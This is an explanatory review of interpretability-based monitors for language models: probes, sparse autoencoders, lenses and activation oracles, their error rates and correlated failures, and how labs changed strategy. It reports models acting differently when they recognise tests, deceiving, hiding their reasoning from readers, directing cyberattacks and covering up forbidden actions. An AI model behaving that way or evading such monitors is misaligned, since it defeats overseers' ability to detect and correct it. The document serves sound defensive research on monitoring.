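A threshold-free score such as AUROC can show whether a reader did poorly because it lost the signal or because its threshold was badly set. On the self-deletion task, probes and GPT-5.2's numerical scores had similar AUROCs, so the probes' lead on the main measure came mostly from better thresholds. Developers of monitors should also report recall at a fixed false positive rate.

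Finally, an intervention tests whether the model uses what the reader detects. The section-sign experiment used a direction built from prompts that described the user as either an evaluator or a real person. As a detector, it was no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of 0.485. Yet adding it to the activations raised the rate of section signs on a set of harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A reader can fail as a detector even when its direction strongly affects behaviour, so detection tests and interventions can't replace each other.

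### One case in 10,000

Most comparisons use about as many positive cases as negative ones, but the behaviour may be very rare in real use. Suppose one case in 10,000 is positive, and a reader detects 90% of positives with a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million cases, 100 are positive. The reader flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 negatives, so under 1% of its flags are correct.

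A second reader can check the flagged cases. If it has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first reader's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. The share of correct flags rises to about 45%. The same result follows from the odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Each independent flag multiplies the odds by 90, from 1 in 9,999 to about 0.009 and then to 0.81.

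If the second reader makes exactly the same errors, it confirms every false alarm and adds nothing. Even a modest overlap is costly:

| Rule for raising an alarm | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both flag, second repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Both flag, identical errors | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
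| Either flags, independent errors | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends, as a general rule, requiring both flags when the readers' false alarms differ and accepting either flag when their misses differ. Its demonstration paired SAE features, whose false alarm rate doubled with each change in the data, with a handwritten rule. Requiring both flags produced no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because the handwritten rule had none on its own, so the pair could not have had any.

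Different readers' errors are rarely independent, though it is easy to assume they are. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes that adding language-model judges helps less than one would expect from their number, because they share errors. Two probes trained on the same data may well rely on the same misleading cue, which is probably less likely for a probe and a text monitor.

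A developer can use harmless data to measure how many false alarms two readers share. If each reader flags about 1,000 of 100,000 harmless cases, both should flag the same case about ten times by chance. If they share 100, the second reader also raises a tenth of the first one's false alarms. A test on 1,000 cases would be far too small to show this difference.

### Choosing a reader

Most of the options are too expensive to run on all of a model's traffic. A linear or attention probe can score every token, and a slower method can check the cases that the probe flags or scores as uncertain. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the slower method was a language model, which had to read only about 8% of prompts.

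Even a few labels from real use are worth collecting. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved their probe, and that with more examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic training data still helped with 256 real examples.

When an investigator has a specific question about a small number of transcripts, the choice of reader depends more on whether labels are available than on cost. If there are plenty of labels, a probe is the natural choice, and a word-frequency classifier takes only minutes to add as a check. Without labels, it is best to ask a language model about the text first, then use an oracle for what the text may not reveal. If the question is which part of the input decided the outcome, gradients are the best-supported method.

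An investigator who doesn't know what the problem is can't label examples of it. Lenses and natural language autoencoders can suggest what to look for, but their suggestions are wrong or vague often enough that each one needs to be confirmed by another method. A lens takes little enough compute to run over a whole transcript, and an autoencoder can then describe the few tokens that look most interesting.

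| Aim | Labels available | Start with | Cost per token | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring | Hundreds or more, some from real use | Linear or attention probe, with a language model for uncertain cases | Tiny for the probe; a language model on a small share of traffic | Recall at the chosen false positive rate, on data from real use |
| Cheap monitoring | None | Jacobian lens scores for words chosen in advance | Tiny, once someone has computed the lens | Scores on ordinary traffic about the same topics |
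| A known question | Hundreds or more | Linear probe, then attention or non-linear probe | Tiny to small | Word-frequency classifier and OOD test |
| A known question | Few or none | Language model reading the text, then an activation oracle with fixed answer options | A language-model run per question | The oracle without activations |
| Which part of the input decided the outcome | A few of the model's decisions | Gradients or relevance patching | Roughly two or three times an ordinary run of the model | Change that part of the input and rerun the model |
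| An unknown problem | None | Jacobian lens, then a natural language autoencoder on selected tokens | One large matrix multiplication for the lens; about 500 written tokens per activation for the autoencoder | Agreement across neighbouring tokens, then an intervention |

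## What the failure of one method says about the others

Suppose a linear probe for deception ranks a model's honest and deceptive replies no better than chance. We can safely conclude that this probe failed, with its particular weights, training data, layer and tokens. A stronger claim is that linear probes can't read deception in this model. An even stronger claim is that no method can read it from the activations, which would make it pointless to try an oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

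To rule out linear probes in general, an investigator would have to show that no set of weights works at any reasonable layer or token, even with good training data. Ruling out every method of reading internal states is even harder, because the methods differ in what they can compute, what they learn from and how they fail.

### What follows from logic alone

Some inferences between methods need no experiments. A neural network with a hidden layer can copy any linear probe, so the best network fits a given training set at least as well as the best linear probe does:

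lowest training loss of any network ≤ lowest training loss of any linear probe

If even the best network can't fit the labels, no linear probe can. But the failure of linear probes doesn't show that a more complex method will fail, because a network can fit some labels that no linear probe can, such as the sign of the product of two entries in the state vector.

An attention probe whose query vector q is zero weights all tokens equally, so attention probes can reproduce any linear probe with mean pooling. They can't reproduce every last-token probe, because an attention probe can single out the last token only if something in that token's activation distinguishes it from the others. Single SAE features and lens scores behave almost exactly like linear probes, so if no linear probe can separate the classes at a given layer and token, no single feature or lens score is likely to.

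These rules apply to the best probe in each class, which training may not find. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, makes this point about neural networks in general, and the essay-marking networks that performed worse than linear probes are an example. The rules are also useless on small datasets, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels there, leaving no failure to draw conclusions from.

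This ordering no longer holds on unfamiliar data. Suppose an activation's first entry tracks whether a statement is true, its second tracks whether the prompt asked for honesty, and the two always agree in training. A probe that reads only the first entry then fits the training data as well as one that reads only the second. On new data where the entries always disagree, the first probe is always right and the second is always wrong, though both are linear. A network trained on the same data could learn to use either entry. In experiments, non-linear probes did better than linear ones on ToxicChat's unfamiliar prompts but worse on unfamiliar essay topics.

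No method can extract information that its input lacks, because processing can't add information. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, notes that this holds only if the processing has no other source of information. An oracle also draws on its own weights, so its success where a probe failed is good evidence that the activation contains the information only if the same oracle fails without the activation.

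Information can be present without being readable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who can't decrypt them can't use that information. Decrypting the messages makes it usable, much as a later layer of a language model can make information usable by a linear probe.

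Researchers disagree about what a flexible probe's success shows about the model when a linear probe has failed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that there is no difference between a probe that finds structure in the activations and one that learns the task. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that the distinction is valid in information theory, and that the two sides' criteria for choosing a probe largely agree in practice. The dispute matters less than it might seem for diagnosing a failure, because success on a fair test shows that the information was in the activations whichever side is right.

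### How far each kind of failure spreads

Whether a second reader will fail too depends mostly on why the first one did.

| Readers affected | Typical causes |
|---|---|
| Every reader of the same activations | Absent information; wrong layer or token; a bug in the extraction code; wrong labels in the test set |
| Every reader trained on labels for the property | Wrong training labels; a cue that goes with the label; too few examples; training data unlike the test data |
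| Linear probes | A label that depends on a product of entries |
| Probes with mean pooling | Brief evidence in a long text |
| Sparse autoencoders | A faint property that the dictionary drops |
| Lenses | A property that no single word names |
| Activation oracles | A habit of answering "No"; vague answers |
| Natural language autoencoders | Training that rewards reconstruction and so tolerates false details |

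Researchers need labels to score any method, including one trained without them, so wrong test labels affect the results of every method. If a model makes an honest mistake and researchers label it a lie in the test set, they will mark an oracle wrong for correctly describing the mistake.

A poor choice of layer also hurts methods that otherwise have little in common. When Bauer and colleagues moved their oracle's input from layer 18, halfway through the model, to layer 22, its AObench score rose by 0.025, and giving it five neighbouring layers raised the score by about 0.05. Replacing a failed probe with an oracle at the same layer doesn't test whether the layer was the problem.

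Faults in labelled data affect non-linear probes as well as linear ones. If the linear probe learned from the data to recognise a system prompt, a larger network trained on the same data will probably just recognise the prompt more accurately. A method that never used those labels avoids this fault, so it is more informative to try next.

A fault peculiar to one method is almost no evidence against the others, and sometimes a small repair removes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, which is a reason to distrust the descriptions but not to distrust probes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey built the J++ lens to repair the Jacobian lens, which it can directly replace. Oracles are sensitive even to how activations are inserted into the model. Bauer and colleagues ran no formal comparison, but every oracle they trained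 on Qwen3 8B did much worse when they inserted activations the way a natural language autoencoder does, so a team that had tried only that version would have formed a lower opinion of oracles.

Methods that read activations can also share false successes. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* points out that text inversion could explain the success of any such method, not only of oracles.

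A model trained to hide from one reader can also become harder for other readers to read.

### Updating after a second failure

Suppose a linear probe has failed, and the investigator assigns rough probabilities to three explanations: 0.3 that the information is absent from the model's activations, 0.3 that it is stored non-linearly, and 0.4 that the setup was faulty, meaning that the information is present but bad labels or a badly chosen layer hid it.

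The investigator then trains a non-linear probe with the same labels and layer. If the information is absent, this probe fails with probability 0.95, since it might appear to succeed by using an irrelevant cue. If the information is stored non-linearly, the probe fails with probability 0.2. If the setup is faulty, the probe fails with probability 0.9, because it has the same fault.

Suppose it does fail. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of failure gives

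absent: 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285

non-linear storage: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.060

faulty setup: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.360

Dividing by the total, 0.705, gives about 0.40, 0.09 and 0.51. The second failure makes non-linear storage much less likely, but it lowers the probability that the information is present only from 70% to 60%.

Other outcomes would have been more informative. The investigator could have relabelled the examples and chosen a new layer before training the non-linear probe. Suppose this cuts the chance that an original fault also ruins the new probe from 0.9 to 0.3:

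| Explanation | Before | Same setup, probe fails | New setup, probe fails | Same setup, probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent information | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Non-linear storage | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Faulty setup | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Information present (sum of the two rows above) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

If a method fails with a new setup, the chance that the information is present falls to 39%, a drop three times as large as after a failure with the old setup. A success changes the probabilities most, although "non-linear storage" would then include cases like Othello-GPT, where the label combined two variables that the model stored linearly.

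The gap widens with repeated failures. If each failure counted as independent evidence, bringing the probability of absence to 90% would take 46 failed non-linear probes with the original labels and layer, but only three failures with a new setup each time. The figure of 46 is an underestimate, because probes that share a fault don't fail independently. If one fault ruins them all, the failures after the first add no evidence.

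All of these inputs are guesses. An investigator who has already checked the labels and swept the layers should start with a probability much lower than 0.4 that the setup is faulty. If that probability were 0.05 and the rest were split evenly among the other explanations, the same second failure would matter far more.

### Oracle researchers who remain optimistic

Jakkli and colleagues, who reported the oracle failures, reached a conclusion close to this arithmetic. They called their results a meaningful negative update on oracles in their current form, but remained optimistic about this family of methods. They acknowledged that they might have tested the method wrongly or used it for the wrong things. They thought the limitations probably came from the training data and methods, and proposed training oracles on models' written reasoning and teaching them to express uncertainty.

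The proposal to use written reasoning made it possible to test whether the training data was to blame, and Bauer and colleagues soon did so. When they replaced the web text in the context-prediction task with the target model's own reasoning, and changed nothing else, the AObench score rose slightly, from 0.244 to 0.274. This gain and the correction from accuracy to AUROC on yes/no questions suggest that some of the earlier failures were due to particular oracles and tests.

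Bauer and colleagues say that the failures of current oracles are no reason to rule out the approach. They concede that in many settings an investigator could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning, and they expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their thinking without writing it down. Their position is defensible, but it still rests mostly on predictions. Nanda worked on both studies, so their conclusions are not independent.

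### Two laboratories change strategy

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from the separate goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own, and most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of thought and agents. They now choose a concrete safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and start with the simplest methods, including probes.

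The disappointing results of SAEs don't mean that all work with activations will disappoint. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the field's years of work on them.

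The Google DeepMind team had predicted that SAE probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. After the negative results, they lowered the priority of SAE research, but they still consider SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls that the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when they were improving reconstruction scores, and more once they asked what SAEs could do on objective tasks.

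Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, describes the more modest goal of partial reading as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques catching what is missed. This depends on the other techniques missing different things, but the errors of different reading methods often overlap.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into understandable components, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to explain real incidents, including cyberattacks that AI systems directed at real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is the concern about text monitors. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's supports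 this concern.

The team found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but translating activations into text has proved easier. Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that do this, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Anthropic now relies more on reading activations than it did before, and Google DeepMind treats it as one of its advantages.

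The 2026 essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes this change of strategy. It argues that judging this research by task scores selects whatever beats methods that need no internal access, whether or not it produces understanding. The essay cites natural language autoencoders as failing on both counts, because their descriptions are hard to trace and may be invented. This is a serious worry for someone who wants to understand a model, but a monitor that reads only text is the right comparison when the goal is to replace a failed deception probe.

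In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) thinks that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each get something important right and miss something. He proposes instead training models directly to explain activations, as he and his colleagues did with predictive concept decoders. None of these researchers treats the failure of one method as a reason to abandon the others.

### The sceptics' case

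Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are much harsher about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain behaviour through particular neurons and the connections between them. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they say that for strategic purposes "we should assume it will not work out".

One argument against explaining a language model from its smallest parts is that the model may be too complex, just as the weather is too complex for meteorologists to forecast by following molecules. A large model's abilities also take up terabytes of weights, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including unusual cases, where risks often arise.

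They also point to a record of disappointing results from interpretability methods, most recently SAEs. Saliency maps were supposed to show which parts of an image determined a classifier's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. In a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

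This induction is reasonable, because an assumption becomes less credible when many methods that rely on it fail in different ways. Here, the assumption is that models work through mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. A linear probe doesn't need that assumption. It predicts one property from one activation, so the argument about compressing terabytes into a paragraph doesn't apply to it. The point about unusual cases is still relevant, because probes often fail on data unlike their training data.

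Hendrycks and Hiscott are pessimistic about some work on activations, but they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Linear probes and steering do something similar. Their argument is therefore a reason to avoid explaining the model neuron by neuron, but it doesn't give someone whose probe has failed a reason to stop reading activations. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, observes that interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even as their successes grow in number.

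### When repeated failures count

Failures start to count against a whole family of methods when its members fail for unrelated reasons on tests they had a real chance of passing. A model that gives sensible hints about a secret word provides such a test, because its activations must carry information about the word at some point. If every probe, lens and oracle had failed on such models, that would have been strong evidence against reading activations at all. Several of them succeed, so activations can be read in at least some cases. It is still unclear whether any method can detect a particular property, such as deception in unfamiliar situations, well enough to be worth using.

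Defenders of a family of methods may be tempted to do the opposite and answer every failure with "another method might work". No number of failures could disprove this claim, though a single success would prove it. It may also be trivially true, because some conceivable method could work out the answer from any activation that preserves the text. The claim therefore doesn't help researchers decide whether the next method is worth trying.

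A prediction becomes testable once someone names the method, the data, the amount of effort and the result that would count as failure. Google DeepMind made a testable prediction about SAE probes, and when it failed, the team changed its priorities. The team aims to limit exploratory work to two weeks. Researchers then look for an objective task that could confirm their findings, and move on if there is none. Changing the measure after a bad result can still be legitimate, as the switch to AUROC was, if researchers apply the new measure to the competing methods too.

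Giving up on a method too early is also a mistake. Most of the field stopped reading individual neurons, the units inside a model's MLP layers, because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14 for how well people could interpret them, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field misread the evidence, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained.

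Cammarata attributes the problem partly to weak tools and partly to flaws in the early models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier, had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. The figures for language models are harder to compare because the 2023 studies used other models and stricter or different criteria. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

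Other work from November 2026 supports the reappraisal. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They interpreted those contributions with the Jacobian lens, a tool from another family of methods, which helped to revive neuron-level analysis after researchers had largely abandoned it.

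In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without labels generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
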